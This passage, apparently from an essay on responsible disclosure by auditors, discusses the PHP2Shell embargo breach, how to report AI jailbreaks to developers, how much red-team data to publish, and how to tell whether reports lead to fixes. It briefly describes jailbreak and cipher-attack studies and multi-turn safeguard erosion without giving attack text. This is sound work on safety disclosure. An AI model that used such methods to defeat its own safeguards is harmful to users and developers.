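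Chainguard, one of those distributors, published its fixed versions about six hours before the new release time. Attackers could then study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other security vendors had confirmed real attacks and that disclosure guidelines therefore justified an early release. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that the vendors had seen only probing and attempts. He also said that close to 100 vendors were keeping to the embargo. Barnes argues that no embargo could survive if probing were enough to end it, because someone is always probing.

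Barnes is right about that, but Lorenc's second argument is harder to dismiss. He said Chainguard had found the flaw independently in one night, using its own tools and an AI model with a basic prompt. Chainguard did have a hint, because one of the original researchers had said that something was coming in PHP. Still, if a hint and a basic prompt are enough, an embargo can't keep a flaw secret for long. If the chance of someone hostile finding the same flaw were 20% each month, it would be about 49% over a 90-day embargo.

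Greig reports that companies and governments responded to the alarm by taking hundreds of websites offline, and TVP World's *Hacking attempts surge as companies, governments rush to patch PHP flaws* (2026) mentions emergency shutdowns of banking, airline, rail and tax services. A release on the planned day would also have set off a rush to update, so the leak did not cause all of this disruption. But it left distributors with less time to prepare and gave attackers a head start.

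It is harder to say what the quick fix prevented. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts came on 17 October and that mass activity began shortly after the release. By 26 October, one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Another researcher recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers he had set up to be easy to attack. No successful attack on a real organisation was publicly known.

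The fix may have arrived in time, or the attack may have been too unreliable to use widely. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. One reason to think it did not is that the security firm Trail of Bits said it had a working attack on ordinary servers, though it kept the attack private. Greig cites an estimate that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive the fix, and on 23 November Arghire's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026) reported a related flaw that made a similar attack possible again.

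### What carries over to audits

Auditors can easily adopt the first three steps: a private report, time for the company to check it, and a fixed date for publication. The last step is simpler for them than for PHP's developers, because a platform or an AI developer that runs its product on its own servers can change it for everyone at once, without waiting for users to install anything. The exception is an AI model that people have downloaded, because the developer can't recall the copies.

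Fixing the problem is the main difficulty. TikTok could take a day to retrain the moderator who approved 16 false ads, but it might need much longer to fix a process that lets one person overrule the software. A weakness in an AI model may also remain after the developer fixes its responses to particular prompts. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) cites an article on this subject, "The patch model is breaking", by MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI tests.

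An auditor should not promise to wait until the problem is fixed. Delaying publication is worthwhile if the company can reduce the danger in the meantime and if publication would teach abusers something they could not easily learn on their own. Most ad tests fail the second condition. Anyone who wants to spread a false polling date can submit an ad containing one to TikTok and see whether it is approved, so a few days' notice to the company is enough. A new and reliable way to defeat a model's safeguards meets the second condition and may justify a delay of weeks or months.

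At least six weeks before publishing *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), researchers disclosed the attack to the two AI companies whose systems they had tested. Both companies reproduced the attack with AISI and began work on defences. The paper leaves out important details of the method, the attack text and the code.

Researchers without a government partner can struggle even to deliver a report. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how its team emailed Anthropic's address for safety reports twice, in April and May 2026, and received no meaningful feedback. The team then wrote to Anthropic researchers whose addresses it had found on papers, and one promised to pass on the report. OpenAI's support staff thanked the team and forwarded its findings. The two papers describe different attacks, and Anthropic may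 have judged this one less urgent, but a company that wants advance notice should at least tell people whether it has read their reports.

Auditors should also read a reporting channel's conditions. OpenAI invites encrypted reports of security incidents but says that people must share the information "unconditionally". An auditor can tell OpenAI when they will publish, but shouldn't expect to make the report conditional on a promise from OpenAI.

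When a weakness affects several companies, the auditor should tell them all on the same day and give them the same deadline, so that the slowest company doesn't control when the public finds out. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026), a study of systems that let AI agents buy things, followed this approach. The team notified Google and two smaller projects on 6 July 2026, set a 90-day limit, and published a version without the working attacks in the meantime. Google's reward programme declined the reports and the other two had not replied when that version appeared, but because the date was fixed, none of them could block publication by staying silent.

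Notifying everyone affected by a flaw is difficult when dozens of products use the same model. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues, proposed a central body that would pass reports of AI flaws to every company affected. Auditors would not have to guess which companies use a model, but the body would be one more place from which a report could leak.

Some researchers see no need to tell companies. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how models' safeguards hold up over long conversations, says it gave developers no advance notice because the successful approaches were already widely known. That is a good reason to publish without delay, but a weak one for not sending developers the results, since a developer may know about a general weakness without knowing that its latest model still has it.

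### How much to publish

The more an auditor publishes, the more other people can check and the more an abuser can copy.

| What the auditor releases | What others can check | What an abuser could reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates only | The arithmetic | The name of the weakest platform or model |
| Categories with redacted examples | Whether the auditor's idea of a failure is reasonable | The kinds of request that tend to succeed |
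| Full prompts or ads | Whether the same items still get through | The items themselves |
| Full data, to vetted researchers only | Every grade and every decision | Nothing, unless someone leaks it |

Readers need to know what the auditor counted as a failure as well as the failure rate. How much else to publish depends on which part of the test is dangerous. Most ad tests contain nothing dangerous, because the auditors copied falsehoods that were already in circulation, and publishing the full text lets readers judge whether each ad broke a rule. When a tester openly asks a chatbot for a suicide plan, the auditor can safely print the question but not the answer. When a tester uses a new trick to get the answer, the prompt is dangerous too, and the auditor should publish only the rate and the general type of method.

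In 2022, Anthropic had to decide whether to release its 38,961 red-team conversations. One reason to release them was that few other researchers could afford to collect such data. Ganguli and colleagues had spent at least $60,000 on the workers alone, and at least ten times as much once they counted engineering and computing. Others could use the data to build filters for harmful content or to automate red-teaming. Researchers had also found an earlier public collection of about 5,000 conversations useful.

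The team worried about misuse, bad press, offending readers and exposing personal information. It removed everything a software filter flagged as personal, such as phone numbers and street addresses, and kept its own harmlessness scorer private. It consulted academics and representatives of three other companies, who generally favoured release, but still felt it had decided "in a vacuum". It noted that the field had no shared rules for publishing such findings, and it wanted a neutral forum to discuss them.

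The 2026 studies of new attacks disclose less. The AISI-supported team withheld its attack text, and *ADVERSA* omits its successful prompts but offers them to researchers who ask. This is probably partly because models can now do more damage. A model that misbehaved in 2022 often produced an insult, while a current one might competently help with an attack. Anthropic's recent reports also give outsiders mostly rates and descriptions, and the company redacted much of the evidence behind METR's October assessment.

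Each vetted researcher who receives the full data adds to the risk of a leak. If every recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that it gets out is about 10% with ten recipients and 63% with a hundred, which is roughly the number of vendors involved in the PHP embargo. An auditor with dangerous data should therefore share it with only a few people, including at least one who has no reason to want the audit to be right.

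Publishing every prompt also lets a company fix its system's responses to those exact prompts and nothing else. An auditor can instead publish a random half and keep the other half for a retest. To prove later that the hidden half has not changed, the auditor can publish its hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing even one word of the file would give a different code, but nobody can work out the prompts from the code alone.

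### Does a report lead to a fix?

Companies often act on the specific items in a report, as Meta did with the ads the Tech Transparency Project found. There is less evidence that they fix the system that let those items through.

In the PHP case, outside reports clearly sped up a repair. The developers had known about signs of trouble for two years, and the Foundation says the reports in August made the full danger clear. Those reports were private, and the developers acted because they had proof that the attack worked. Publicity came only at the end. The Foundation had also expanded its security staff that year, which made a quick repair easier. A company that doesn't want to spend money on a problem may need more pressure than a private report.

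A study of facial analysis software offers better evidence about publicity. In 2018 *Gender Shades*, an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, showed that products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ often misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' products for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, and found error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group.

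The comparison makes it more likely that being named mattered, but it isn't conclusive because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time. Those two companies may have started out worse, or improved just as much.

The ad retests in Brazil and Ireland had no such comparison, so the better results may not have been due to Global Witness's reports. The companies may have been planning the changes already. In Ireland, TikTok faced both bad press and a complaint to the EU's regulator, so even if outside pressure worked, the retest can't show which kind.

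Luck is another possible cause, because auditors tend to retest after a bad result. Suppose many platforms each approve half of all false ads, and an auditor sends eight ads to each. About one platform in seven will approve six or more. If the auditor retests only those, their average will fall from 6.3 approvals to four even though the platforms haven't changed. This effect, called regression to the mean, can't explain a fall as large as TikTok's in Ireland, but it could explain many smaller improvements.

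An auditor could separate some of these causes by staggering the report. Suppose the platform approved 40 test items. The auditor picks 20 at random, reports them, retests all 40 two weeks later and then reports the rest. If the platform now approves 20% of the reported items and 70% of the others, the report probably accounts for the 50-point gap. The fall from 100% to 70% among the unreported items could be due to chance, a wider repair or something unrelated. Checking for a wider repair would also require testing a country or product that the report did not mention. Auditors should not hold back half a report if the delay could get someone hurt, so the method suits an audit of false election ads months before a vote, but not an audit of a chatbot that gives suicide advice to children.

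### The company's right of reply

Before publishing, an auditor should send the company the main findings and ask for a response. This is separate from giving the company time to fix the problems, which can take months, whereas a reply takes days. The company deserves a chance to reply even if the problems can't be fixed.

A company's reply can improve the audit. Readers of the Irish test learned only from TikTok's reply that its software had reportedly flagged all 16 ads. The company may also spot an error, such as an ad the auditor counted as approved when nobody had reviewed it. To check, it needs the account details and submission times, so an email asking for comment on "some ads" doesn't give it a fair chance to respond.

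A company notified before publication may use the time to hide the problem or to brief reporters against the auditor. An auditor can limit this risk by finishing the test, saving the evidence and giving any regulator a copy before contacting the company. Amnesty International gave Meta at least 11 days to respond to its Brazilian test, which is generous for a request for comment. Meta did not respond, and this did not delay the report.

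Auditors should include the main points of the company's reply in the published report, even unwelcome ones, and state whether they changed any result. If the company doesn't reply, auditors should report that without treating silence as an admission. If a reply blames an individual moderator, auditors should leave out anything that could identify that person.

### What auditors should reveal about themselves

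Auditors should tell readers who paid for the test, whether the funder competes with the company, and whether the auditor is campaigning for a law that a bad result would help pass. In 2022 the Washington Post revealed that Meta had paid a consulting firm, Targeted Victory, to spread negative stories about TikTok. A rival could also pay for an audit. A funder's interest doesn't make the results false, but it can affect which platform the auditor tests and which results the public sees.

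Auditors should report the platforms that passed and the tests that produced no findings. Suppose a platform approves 20% of false ads. In a test of four ads, the chance that it approves three or more is only 2.7%. If a group runs that test in ten countries, the chance of at least one such result rises to 24%. Publishing only that country's result would badly mislead readers about the platform, even though the result was accurate. To guard against suspicion of selective reporting, the group can record a list of planned tests with someone outside the group beforehand and publish a line on each of them afterwards.

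The same applies to accidents. If a test ad went live by mistake, the report should state how long it ran and how many people saw it. These figures would also help other auditors estimate the risk of their own tests, which they now mostly have to guess.

### Results from a test that should not have happened

If an auditor or critic concludes after a test that it was unethical, the argument for publishing anyway is that the people it deceived have already been harmed, and suppressing the results would keep anyone from benefiting. Someone else might also repeat the test to learn the answer. The University of Zurich at first took a similar position on the Reddit experiment, but the researchers later decided not to publish.

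The argument against publishing studies that obtained their data unethically is that it encourages more of them. Researchers want publications, and they have little reason to follow ethical rules if journals accept papers regardless of how the data were obtained. Publication can also hurt the same people again, for example by making it easy to find the forum posts in which someone discussed a rape.

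An auditor who gives up academic credit can still warn the public, though. The Minnesota researchers withdrew their paper on faulty Linux patches but published the details of the patches, which let kernel developers check what had happened. A journal should normally reject a paper based on a seriously unethical test. But if the test uncovered a continuing danger, such as a chatbot that gives children instructions for self-harm, the researchers should still tell the company and the regulator at once.

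Auditors should also tell the public if the company doesn't act or if users need to protect themselves, and they should describe openly how they got the information. Where an acceptable test could show the same thing, another team should run it and publish those results instead. This would often be easy with an AI model, since the new team needs only the prompts and an account. It would be harder with the Reddit experiment, because its main result was about how unsuspecting people responded. That result doesn't reveal a specific flaw that a company could fix, so the case for publishing it over the objections of the people involved is much weaker.
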